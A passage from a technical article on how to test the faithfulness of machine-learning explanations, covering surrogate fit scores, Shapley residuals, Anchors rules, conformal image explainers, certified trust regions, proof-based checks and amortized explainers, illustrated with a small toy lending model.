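| Vanilla Gradients | Adds noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
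| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradients × Input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

They use this common description to derive what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Each surrogate of the allowed form has a largest loss over all possible inputs, and d is the smallest of these losses. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest loss on some other neighbourhood is at least d.

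In the toy model, d corresponds to an error of 2. With x1 fixed, adding the outputs for the inputs where x2 and x3 are equal and subtracting the outputs for the inputs where they differ gives 8 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 8 for the model, but 0 for any weighted sum. The errors on those four inputs must make up the difference of 8, so at least one of them is 2 or more, whatever the weights, kernel or sample size.

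The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It follows almost directly from the definition of d, and its proof constructs a neighbourhood around whichever input the explanation fits badly, which may be an input nobody cares about. If the surrogate's form can represent the model exactly, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

Han and colleagues also tested how much the choice matters in practice. In one experiment, they explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on the World Health Organization's life-expectancy data. They took the features each method ranked lowest and either set them to zero or added random noise to them. If the ranking is good, changing these features should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradients × Input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when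 noise was added. The results were similar on a dataset of home-loan applications and on other models.

Each group of methods outperformed the others on the kind of alteration closest to its own, which is also the kind a self-fidelity check uses. So if LIME has an R² of 0.95 and C-LIME has one of 0.90, LIME's explanation isn't necessarily better, because each score is measured on the neighbourhood that favours its method.

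Sometimes the method's own changes to the input miss the model's behaviour altogether. Han and colleagues give periodic functions as an example. Suppose the model is sin(πx), the input is x = 1 and switching the feature off means setting it to 0. The output is 0 in both cases, so a method that only switches the feature on and off will give it a weight of 0 and find no error, even though the output is 1 at x = 0.5.

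### Fresh samples, outputs and labels

Even on a suitable neighbourhood, a score can overstate the surrogate's fit if it is computed on the samples used to fit it. Suppose the explainer of the toy model draws only the original input and the three versions with one feature off. The outputs are 18, 8, 10 and 10. A surrogate with a constant and three weights can match any four outputs on these inputs. Here it is −8 + 10·x1 + 8·x2 + 8·x3, with an R² of exactly 1. On the remaining four inputs, it is wrong by 8 on two and its R² is −0.71, which is worse than always predicting the average output for those four.

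Machine learning practitioners usually score a model on held-out data, which they didn't use to fit it. In 2022, Han and colleagues knew of no implementation of LIME that did this, and they warned that LIME could overfit when it draws few samples. Held-out data is easy to get here because the explained model will give an output for any altered input. An explainer can always draw a second sample and score the surrogate on that.

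For a classifier, a surrogate can try to match either the model's probability for a class or its final decision, and the choice can change the score a great deal. LIME accepts both. Suppose a lender approves an application when the toy model's output exceeds 5. The surrogate in the first table exceeds 5 on the same five inputs as the model, so the two agree on 100% of decisions, even though every surrogate prediction is off by 2. If the explainer instead records approvals as 1 and refusals as 0 and fits a new weighted sum to those values, R² is 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the outputs. All three scores measure how well a weighted sum fits the same model on the same eight inputs.

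A surrogate can also match all of the model's decisions while leaving out features that affect the score. When x1 has a coefficient of 100 and the threshold is 50, x1 alone determines every decision, so a surrogate that omits x2 and x3 always agrees with the model. It faithfully describes who gets approved, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know why one applicant scored 108 and another 100.

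### A separate leftover for each feature

R² gives one number for the whole explanation, which is too coarse to show which features it describes badly. In the toy model, the weighted sum describes x1 perfectly and x2 badly, so a useful check would flag only x2. *Shapley Residuals*, a 2021 paper by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues that followed up their criticism of Shapley values, introduces a check of this kind.

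The eight possible sets of present features can be drawn as the corners of a cube, each labelled with the output v(S). Each edge joins two sets that differ by one feature, and its value is that feature's marginal contribution, the change in v when the feature is added. To examine x2, we keep the values on the four edges where x2 is added and set all the others to 0.

These edge values are usually inconsistent, in the sense that the total change between two corners depends on the route. Going from the empty set to {x2, x3} by adding x2 first gives 0 + 0 = 0, but adding x3 first gives 0 + 8 = 8. If x2 always contributed the same amount, every route would agree. The method therefore looks for the nearest consistent values. It assigns a number to each corner so that the differences along the edges come as close as possible, by least squares, to the values for x2. The total change from the empty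 set to the full set under this assignment is the Shapley value, and the remaining differences form the Shapley residual:

| Edge | Value for x2 | Nearest consistent value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing → {x2} | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| {x3} → {x2, x3} | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Nothing → {x3} | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| {x2} → {x2, x3} | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Each row occurs twice on the cube, once without x1 and once with it, and the edges that add x1 have residual 0. The squared residuals sum to 32, so the residual has length √32, half the length of the marginal contributions of x2, which is √128. The same holds for x3. For x1, every marginal contribution is 10, so every route gives the same total and the residual is zero. Raising the coefficient of x1 to 100 leaves all three ratios unchanged, although it raised R² to 0.998.

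Kumar and colleagues use a model of the same shape, x1 + 2·x2·x3, to show what Shapley values leave out. At the input (1,1,1), its Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1, the same as those of the plain sum x1 + x2 + x3. Increasing x2 has a larger effect than increasing x1 in the product model but the same effect in the plain sum, and only the residuals distinguish the two models. The residual for a group of features can be computed by adding its members' residuals. For x2 and x3 together it is zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

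Interactions can also make an influential feature look irrelevant. In another of their examples, a university's model scores applicants by g + d − 2·g·d, where g is 1 or −1 for gender and d is 1 or −1 for department, and admits those with a positive score. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected. The KernelSHAP values for both features are 0, because each raises the score by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. The same applicant with the other gender would score 2 and be admitted. The Shapley values correctly add up to the score, but an auditor looking for discrimination would find nothing in them and would have only the non-zero residuals as a warning.

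In the main paper's experiment, Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a small decision tree to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour, and explained 1,000 predictions. For one group of predictions, the Shapley value for light was close to zero but its residual was large. One prediction in this group had a light level of 320 at hour 10. Learning the light level raises the predicted probability of occupancy from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known. These marginal contributions of +0.16 and −0.24 average to −0.04, which looks negligible, but the residual is about 0.7 times as long as the vector they form.

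A residual also depends on how the explainer fills in absent features. A non-zero residual means that features interact in the model if the explainer is KernelSHAP, but it can come from correlations in the data alone if the explainer uses conditional Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues show this with the model x1 + 3·x2, which has no interactions. If the two features have correlation α, the conditional Shapley values at (1,1) are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have length 2α.

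The baseline matters just as much. With the baseline (0,0,1), the toy model reduces to 10·x1 + 8·x2 and all the residuals are zero. A reader who concludes from x3's attribution of 0 that x3 doesn't matter would still be wrong, and the residuals would not reveal the mistake.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. The calculation needs v(S) for every set of features, which is about a million values for 20 features and a billion for 30. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit in that range. A model with many more features would allow only a partial test, such as comparing the effect of adding a feature to the baseline with the effect of removing it from the input. For x2 these effects are 0 and 8, and the difference proves that its contribution depends on other features. Equal effects would not rule out such dependence, because the contribution could still vary for the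 sets in between. It is also not known whether the warnings help anyone. Kumar and colleagues did not test residuals on users, and they expect that practitioners may find them as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

### Fit on average and fit where the reader looks

A surrogate's errors can also be spread unevenly over the neighbourhood, and it may be wrong on the inputs a reader cares about most. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, distinguish two quantities relevant to this problem. Their explanations are weighted sums of at most k yes/no features, counting the constant as one of the k. The neighbourhood consists of random inputs in which each feature independently keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood. At σ = 1, about 27% of the features change. The model's output runs from −1 to 1.

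The fidelity error, which is essentially LIME's loss, is the average of ¼·(g(z) − f(z))² over the whole neighbourhood, where g is the explanation and f the model. The relevance error is the average of ¼·(f(z) − f(x))² over only those inputs z for which g(z) = g(x), where x is the original input. For a classifier with labels −1 and 1, it is the proportion of those inputs that receive a different label from x. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to a high income and a low debt ratio. If 2% of otherwise random applicants with those two characteristics are refused, the relevance error is 0.02.

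A made-up lender shows how the two can disagree. Half of the applicants in the neighbourhood have defaulted recently and, independently, half have a high income. The model approves 20% of those with a recent default and 80% of those without. It approves 60% of those with a high income and 40% of those without. One approved applicant has both a recent default and a high income, and the explanation may name only one of the two:

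| Feature named | Fidelity error of the best fit | Fidelity error if the sum must match this approval | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| High income | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The default is the better explanation by fidelity, since it predicts decisions more accurately across all applicants. But it makes no sense as an explanation of this approval, because the model refuses 80% of the applicants who share it. From the weighted sum, a reader would conclude that this applicant had been refused. Koriche and colleagues avoid such explanations by requiring the sum to equal the model's output at x. They call this condition anchoring, and it is similar to the local accuracy of Shapley values. Among anchored explanations, the high income has the lower error by both measures.

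Anchoring also makes it possible to infer something about relevance from fidelity. If the explanation matches the model at x, then for every input in the indistinguishable set, the surrogate predicts f(x), and the relevance loss equals the fidelity loss. Those inputs contribute at most the whole of the fidelity error, and they make up at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the neighbourhood, which is the probability that all k features keep their values. Therefore

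relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

With k = 5, the multiplier is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The inequality means that a low fidelity error guarantees a fairly low relevance error, but an explanation can be highly relevant and still predict badly for inputs that differ from x on the named features.

The experiments used neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, half for classification and half for regression. After conversion, the datasets had between 12 and 1,652 yes/no features. For ten inputs from each dataset, Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with two anchored methods, an exact solver that searches for the lowest fidelity error for up to two minutes and a faster approximate algorithm. All three methods used the same 5,000 samples per input and could use five features, with σ = 1.

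The first result is that every method's self-reported error, meaning its average fidelity error on the fitted samples, was within 0.005 of its error on the neighbourhood on every dataset. Errors on the classification tasks were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so a difference of that size is small. This is reassuring, but fitting five weights to 5,000 samples leaves little room to overfit, unlike in the example with four samples for four unknowns. Each figure is also an average over ten inputs, so optimistic and pessimistic scores for single explanations could have cancelled out.

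LIME had better fidelity than the exact solver on 14 of the 16 datasets. It could do so because it ignores anchoring, the requirement that an explanation match the model's output at the explained input. Its weighted sum missed that output in all 160 cases, and in 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap was more than 1, over half the distance between the two labels. LIME's advantage tended to be larger where the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.92. The toy model shows the same tradeoff. The surrogate with the lowest squared error, 4, gives 16 for the input whose output is 18. Requiring it to give 18 changes it to −3 + 11·x1 + 5·x2 + 5·x3 and raises the squared error to 5.

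The order reversed on relevance error, which was higher for LIME than for the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last, where every method was nearly perfect. LIME's error was 1.3 times as large at the median, but on a credit-approval dataset it was 0.043 against the solver's 0.007. More data did not help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, the anchored methods had lower relevance errors with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

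These comparisons somewhat favour the anchored methods, since they were built for relevance and LIME was not. Relevance is also a narrow test. Unless different combinations of weights happen to give the same sum, the inputs that an explanation can't distinguish from x are those that share the values of the named features. The relevance error then depends on which features the explanation names and hardly at all on their weights. Comparing the weights still requires the fidelity error, which doesn't show which weights are wrong.

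Koriche and colleagues also derive how many samples would guarantee a fidelity score accurate to within 0.1. For five features out of 100, about 2.9 million are needed, because the guarantee has to cover every explanation the method might have chosen. Once an explanation has been chosen, scoring it on fresh samples takes far fewer. If no single loss exceeds 1, 5,000 fresh samples are enough to estimate the average loss to within about 0.02 with 95% confidence.

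Those samples could also be used to measure relevance. With k = 5 and σ = 1, at least a fifth of them, or about 1,000, share all the named features with the original input, so the explainer only has to average the relevance loss over those. Anchors, a later rule-based method by Ribeiro and colleagues, already reports a similar conditional figure.

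## Explanations that state where they hold

A reader given a fidelity score must still decide whether, say, 0.9 is good enough and which other inputs the explanation applies to. Some methods provide a guarantee instead, by setting a standard first and then searching for an explanation, or a range of inputs, that meets it. Each guarantee depends on an assumption and can fail without warning if that assumption is false.

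### If-then rules with a minimum precision

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replace LIME's weighted sum with a rule. The rule, or anchor, lists conditions that the explained input x meets and that should be enough to fix the prediction whatever the other features are. Its precision is the probability that a randomly altered input z gets the same prediction as x if it meets the conditions in the rule A:

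precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A )

For a classifier, this is 1 minus the relevance error that Koriche and colleagues measured. The other important figure is the share of inputs the rule applies to, known as coverage in papers on Anchors.

Suppose a lender's model has approved an applicant with a high income and a low debt ratio:

| Conditions | Share of altered inputs that meet them | Precision |
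|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.54 |
| High income | 50% | 0.80 |
| Low debt ratio | 40% | 0.75 |
| High income and low debt ratio | 20% | 0.98 |

*MAnchors* (2025) describes the search, which starts with no conditions, tries adding each available one, and estimates the precision of every candidate. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the search keeps the most precise one and adds another condition. If several do, it returns the one that applies to the most inputs. The usual threshold is 0.95, according to *A Sea of Words* (2022). Here the search picks "high income" first and then adds "low debt ratio", which brings the precision to 0.98.

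The program doesn't know these precisions. As *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains, it generally can't compute them exactly and has to estimate them from random samples. Small samples are risky, because a rule with a true precision of only 0.90 has a 12% chance of agreeing with the model on 20 samples out of 20. To accept a rule with 95% confidence, the program needs enough samples that a rule with a precision of 0.95 or less would pass at most 5% of the time. If every sample agrees, that takes 59 samples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If a share p of the samples agree, a sufficient number is

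n = ln(1/0.05) / [ p·ln(p/0.95) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/0.05) ]

An early version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), compared rules with a simpler formula, Hoeffding's bound, which needs many more samples at such high precisions:

| Samples that agree | Samples needed, formula above | Samples needed, Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 600 |
| 98% | 247 | 1,665 |
| 96% | 2,659 | 14,979 |

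These figures are for a single rule chosen in advance. If the search may test 100 rules, a simple correction lowers the error probability allowed for each one from 5% to 0.05%, which raises the number of samples needed for the lender's rule from 247 to 626. Anchors uses a sampling algorithm called KL-LUCB, which relies on the tighter kind of bound and draws most of its samples for the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart.

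The guarantee holds only for the distribution that generates the altered inputs. Suppose that, among applicants who meet both conditions, the model refuses 40% of the self-employed and nobody else. If 5% of the altered applicants are self-employed, the precision is 0.98. The precision falls to 0.80 if half of the real applicants who meet the conditions are self-employed, and drawing more altered samples would not reveal the difference.

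Even on the right distribution, high precision shows only that the conditions are sufficient. Suppose a toy model computes f = 10·x1 + 8·x2·x3 and approves applicants when f is above 5. For the input (1,1,1), the rule "x1 = 1" has a precision of 1, and so does "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1". The search returns the first because it applies to more inputs. The model would have approved this applicant without x1, but a reader might conclude from the rule that x1 was needed. The precision threshold can also be too easy to meet. If a model approves 96% of all altered inputs, a rule with no conditions passes.

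Knowing where a rule applies seems to help people. In a user study, Ribeiro and his co-authors found that anchors let people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations did. However, the share of inputs to which a rule applies is not always available. *A Sea of Words* reports that, for text, the default implementation looks for the shortest rule instead of the most widely applicable one, because measuring that share takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of documents.

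### Image regions calibrated on other images

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to give a guarantee about the next case. The method takes a heatmap from any feature attribution method and cuts it down to a region that should be enough for the model to predict the same class. The user sets the confidence level, such as 95%.

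Calibration uses a set of images that the model was not trained on. For each image, the program keeps only the pixels whose attribution is at or above a threshold, sets the rest to a baseline, and records the highest threshold at which the model still predicts the same class. With 1,000 calibration images and a confidence level of 95%, it then chooses a common threshold that about 950 of the recorded values reach or exceed. For a new image, it displays every pixel whose attribution is at or above the common threshold. Earlier conformal methods for explanations needed reference explanations for calibration, but this one compares only the model's own predictions.

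The theory assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image could have come from the calibration set as easily as any image in it. Under this assumption, the new image's own threshold has at most about a 5% chance of falling below the common one. Photographs from a different hospital or camera may break the assumption, and the common threshold would not change.

Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over images. If owls made up 5% of the images, the method could meet its target even though the classifier lost its prediction on every owl and on nothing else.

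The theorem also has a gap. In their proof, Alkhatib and Lowry treat a region as sufficient whenever the common threshold is no higher than the image's own. But a lower threshold adds pixels, which can change the predicted class, for instance by bringing a second animal into view. Recording the highest threshold below which the class never changes would close the gap, but the regions would be larger.

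The experiments are consistent with this problem. Alkhatib and Lowry trained image classifiers on six datasets, covering animals, playing cards, flowers and everyday photographs. They combined five attribution methods with four ways of setting the threshold, two based on single pixels and two on superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The published results for playing cards duplicate figures from another table, which leaves 100 usable combinations of dataset, attribution method and threshold. In 71 of them, the model kept its prediction on fewer than 95% of test images. With superpixels, the model always kept at least 90% of its predictions, but with one pixel-based version it kept only 78.7% on the dogs and cats dataset. That test had 9,312 images, so chance can't explain the shortfall.

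The best attribution method was FastSHAP, a network trained to predict Shapley values in one pass. On the ten kinds of animal, with one of the superpixel versions, it gave these results:

| Confidence level | Average share of the image displayed | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51.6% | 98.0% |
| 95% | 26.8% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 18.6% | 89.1% |
| 85% | 14.9% | 85.4% |

KernelSHAP came closer to the target, with 94.8% of predictions kept at the 95% level, but its regions covered 94.4% of the image on average. The standard deviation of region size was 23 percentage points, almost exactly what would result from showing the whole image 94.4% of the time and nothing otherwise. If that is what happened, the explanations nearly met the target while conveying almost nothing, so a reader needs the size of the region as well as the confidence level.

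For a single image, the explainer can check more directly by giving the model only the displayed region and seeing whether the predicted class stays the same. This takes one query and requires no assumption about other images. Both checks still depend on the choice of baseline, as attributions do.

### The largest region in which an explanation holds

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from a finished explanation and measure how far it extends. Given an input x₀, a model f and an explanation g that can make predictions, they look for the largest half-width w such that

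1 − |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ θ for every x whose features all lie within w of those of x₀

The threshold θ was 0.75 in their main experiments.

If the toy model's features can take any value, the region where an explanation holds can be calculated exactly. The gradient at (1,1,1) gives the explanation g = 18 + 10·(x1 − 1) + 8·(x2 − 1) + 8·(x3 − 1). The difference between the model and this explanation is 8·(x2 − 1)·(x3 − 1), so the largest error in a region of half-width w around that point is 8w². If the reader can tolerate an error of 0.5, the explanation holds up to w = 0.25. The surrogate −2 + 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 is off by 2 at (1,1,1) itself, so no region around that point meets this tolerance.

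An explainer that can only query the model has to search for w. The algorithm proposes a region and samples points in it, looking for one where fidelity is below θ. If it finds such a point, it tries a smaller region, and if it doesn't, it tries a larger one. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare uniform sampling with two strategies that sample in clusters, one of which concentrates on the clusters where fidelity looks worst.

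With uniform sampling, the probability of missing every violation is at most e^(−Q·s), where Q is the number of queries and s is the share of the region where violations occur. In the toy example, a half-width of 0.26 is slightly too large, and violations occur in 0.29% of the region. A test with 100 queries would wrongly accept this half-width about 75% of the time, and one with 1,000 queries would do so about 5% of the time.

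The value of s isn't available to the explainer, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the corresponding quantity in their bounds from sampled fidelity values. This works if fidelity declines gradually towards its worst value. If the model behaves differently in one tiny region, the samples will probably miss it, and the estimated guarantee will look just as strong.

The search was tested on an artificial model whose correct half-width was known to be 0.1 with ten features. After ten queries per region, the three strategies gave average half-widths of 0.06, 0.037 and 0.142, and after 10,000 queries they gave 0.1, 0.117 and 0.1. The averages of 0.142 and 0.117 are too large, so at least some of those runs certified regions that contained violations.

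On real data, LIME's explanations usually held over much wider regions than SHAP's, but this doesn't make LIME more accurate at the explained input. For one prediction from a credit dataset, LIME's fidelity at the input itself was 0.87, while SHAP typically matches the model exactly there but loses fidelity sooner. For another, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the input, so only SHAP had a region. A certified region also gives some indication of whether nearby inputs have similar explanations. On the same dataset, the certified explanation shared 85% of its top five features with explanations of inputs inside the region and 77% with those of inputs outside it. The difference is modest, and some similarity between nearby inputs is to be expected anyway.

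A method with access to the model's weights can avoid sampling. Neural network verifiers calculate bounds on the output that hold for every input in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies a verifier to circuits, the parts of a network thought to produce a given behaviour. The verifier bounds the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's output on the same input. In the paper's tests on vision models, circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

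Two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, like the sorting algorithms that Lyu and colleagues mention. Hadad and colleagues describe a small logical network whose output always equals its second input. One component computes that output alone, while two others produce the same output together by combining the first input with a value that cancels it out.

Verifying explanations of large language models is harder. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a short list of learned concepts, and transcoders, which use a similar list to imitate one layer's computation. The paper bounds the worst error over activations that arise when synonyms replace words in a sentence. An attack that searches for bad cases gives a lower bound, and a verifier gives an upper bound. In GPT-2, a language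 model from 2019, both bounds rose in later layers, so loose verification alone does not explain the increase. Retraining one autoencoder using the verifier during training cut its upper bound by about 90%.

Because the verifier can't yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model, Ladner and Althoff build a separate region at each layer from observed activations. A paraphrase they didn't try could produce an activation outside these regions. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify narrower statements, such as which words receive the most attention inside the model, over a bounded set of changes to the input.

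### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test explanations of an entire model by using them to prove that the model is accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the core of the method as a verifier program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. A separate proof shows that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Where the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the worst case, so a vague or inaccurate explanation produces a low bound.

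Suppose the toy lender should approve exactly those applicants with x1 = 1. The model approves when its output exceeds 5, so its only mistake is to approve (0,1,1), and its accuracy over the eight inputs is 0.875. Three explanations agree that x1 adds 10 but differ in what they establish about the rest of the model:

| What the rest of the model adds | Inputs proved correct | Bound on accuracy | Cases to check |
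|---|---|---|---|
| Something between −8 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Something between 0 and 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 if x2 and x3 are both present, otherwise 0 | 7 | 0.875 | 4 |

All three statements are true, and the more precise ones give tighter bounds. Running the model on all eight inputs would also prove an accuracy of 0.875, without any explanation. A tight bound is therefore evidence of understanding only if the proof is shorter than this brute-force check.

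Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They explained the networks as paying more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copying the number that received the most attention. From this explanation they built 102 proof strategies, including these:

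| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each by brute force | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy avoids most of the checking by testing only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it is also right on the more varied sequences that combine them. The shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations, which lowers the accuracy they can prove.

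They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when the length of the proof stays the same. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true of all the networks, and the bounds were tighter for the networks where it was closer to true. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in how nearly true it was accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

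A single loose bound is hard to interpret because it may come from a weak proof of a good explanation. The proofs in the last two rows of the table need about the same amount of computation and use the same basic account of the network, but one mathematical technique doubles the proven accuracy.

A complete proof needs no assumption about sampling error or exchangeability, but it depends on the stated set of inputs, here all sequences of four numbers with equal weight, and on the argument and the program being correct. If the argument contains a mistake, the bound could exceed the true accuracy, and nothing in the output would show it. The result also describes average performance, so it doesn't establish whether the explanation is right about a particular output.

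The main obstacle to proofs for larger models is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. The problem gets worse with depth. If each layer can multiply an incoming error by up to 3, an error of 0.001 could reach about 59 after ten layers, even if the layers mostly cancel errors in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

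*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later applied the method to other small networks, which had learned to combine mathematical operations such as reorderings of four or five objects. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same networks, which is some evidence that it is more complete.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model. It builds proofs from a crosscoder, a learned list of concepts that describes the activations at many layers at once. The paper tests this method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Much of the error came from several concepts affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest concept's average share of a neuron's input from 30%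 to 80%, but also increased the error in rebuilding activations by about 20%. The resulting bounds are informative within single layers of one type, but for the whole model they still prove nothing about its performance.

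## Predicting which explanations are bad, and withholding or redoing them

Fidelity scores and certified regions require querying the model for every explanation, and a complete proof takes far more computation. Several methods instead use an easily computed signal to predict which explanations are likely to be bad. The explainer can then withhold those or recompute them more carefully, and accept the rest. The signal may be disagreement among several explainers, the output of a model trained to predict errors, or the explained model's uncertainty about its prediction.

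### Disagreement among trained explainers

An amortized explainer is a model trained to predict, in one pass, an explanation that would otherwise take a lot of computation. Training it requires many examples, but each new explanation then takes almost no computation. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) is an early version that also estimates its own uncertainty.

To create the training examples, they mask one feature at a time, replacing it with zero or with its average, and record how much the explained model's loss increases. The loss measures the model's error against the correct answer. The importance of feature i is its share of the total increase:

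importance(i) = [ loss without i − loss with all features ] / Σ [ loss without j − loss with all features ], summed over all features j

For N training inputs with p features each, this takes N·(p + 1) model outputs. The explainer learns to predict the shares from the input. After training, it needs neither the masking nor the correct answer.

These shares differ from Shapley values. Take the toy model f = 10·x1 + 8·x2·x3 at the input (1,1,1), and suppose the correct answer is 18 and the loss is the absolute error. Masking the features one at a time increases the loss by 10, 8 and 8, so their shares are 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. The Shapley values are 10, 4 and 4, which give shares of 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. For a reader who wants to know what happens without x2, CXPlain's target is closer to the answer.

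To estimate uncertainty, Schwab and Karlen train several explainers, each on a random resample of the training examples. They use the median of the explainers' outputs as the explanation and report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as its uncertainty. That distance shows how much the explanation depends on which examples the explainer was trained on.

Schwab and Karlen tested the estimate on a classifier that told handwritten 8s from 3s with 99.85% accuracy. The explainers divided each image into 196 blocks of four pixels. As a reference, Schwab and Karlen ranked the blocks by how much masking each one changed the classifier's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A block's rank error is the difference between its place in this ranking and its place in the explainer's. For each of 100 test images, they calculated the correlation between the blocks' rank errors and the uncertainty the explainer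 reported for them.

Correlations were significantly higher for ensembles of five explainers than for randomly chosen uncertainties, and significantly higher still for ensembles of 100 (p < 0.001 for both). Schwab and Karlen plot the correlations without stating their averages, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They also calculated the correlations over only the most important 2.5% of each image, or about five blocks, so the correlation for any single image is very noisy.

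The reference ranking comes from almost the same operation as the training examples, so the test can't reveal a fault that both share. Suppose the model is 10·max(x1, x2) + x3 and the input is again (1,1,1). Masking either x1 or x2 alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. All the importance therefore goes to x3, which contributes 1 to an output of 11. Every explainer in the ensemble is trained on examples like this one, so they will tend to give the same wrong answer and their estimated uncertainty will tend to be low, as would their rank error.

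Explainers trained on different samples can also share an error because the data don't determine the answer. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *FADO*. FADO explains data instead of a model. Given a table of observations, it predicts how much intervening on each feature would change the outcome. They trained it on simulated tables, for which they could calculate the true effects.

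Suppose two normally distributed variables, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.5. If X causes Y, moving X from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raises Y by one standard deviation. If Y causes X, moving X has no effect on Y. Flaxman and colleagues point out that such data can't distinguish the two cases, and that FADO then converges to an average of the two effects, weighted by how common each case was in training. With equal weights, it predicts an increase of 0.5 standard deviations, which is wrong in both cases. Recomputing the prediction on resampled data would not reveal the error, because the spread of the predictions would shrink as the dataset grew, while the error would stay at 0.5 standard deviations.

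### Training a second model to predict the error

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, combine a warning signal with a way of improving the explanations it flags. Their starting point is an amortized explainer trained to predict Shapley values. They propose two signals, and the first is disagreement. They train the explainer k times with different random seeds and calculate

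disagreement(x) = (1/d) · Σ variance of feature i's attribution across the k explainers, summed over the d features

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the explainers share. If they all gave x2 a value of 6 in the toy model, the disagreement would be zero, although the exact value is 4. The second signal can detect such an error. It comes from a separate model trained to predict the squared difference between the amortized explanation and a reference explanation of the same input. Exact Shapley values would be the ideal reference, but they usually take too much computation, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues use estimates from sampling.

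A sampled reference adds noise to what the second model learns. If the sampling is unbiased and independent of the amortized explanation,

average squared difference = squared error of the amortized explanation + sampling variance

In the toy model, each random order puts x2 and x3 off by 4 each, in opposite directions, so an average over four orders has an expected squared error of 32/4 = 8. The expected squared difference from this reference is then 8 for a perfect amortized explanation and 16 for one that is off by 2 on both x2 and x3. If sampling variance is about the same for all inputs, the second model can still rank the explanations correctly. But where features interact more strongly, the samples vary more, and the second model may flag a good explanation.

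The predicted errors could also be too low overall, because the algorithm fits the error predictor on the same training data as the explainer. An explainer usually makes smaller errors on examples it has learned from than on new ones. The predictions could still rank new inputs correctly.

The user then chooses the coverage, here the share of inputs whose explanation is accepted without further work. For a coverage of 70%, the program calculates the signal on a separate calibration set and sets the threshold at the value that 70% of those inputs don't exceed. It accepts the amortized explanation for any new input whose signal is at or below the threshold and flags the rest.

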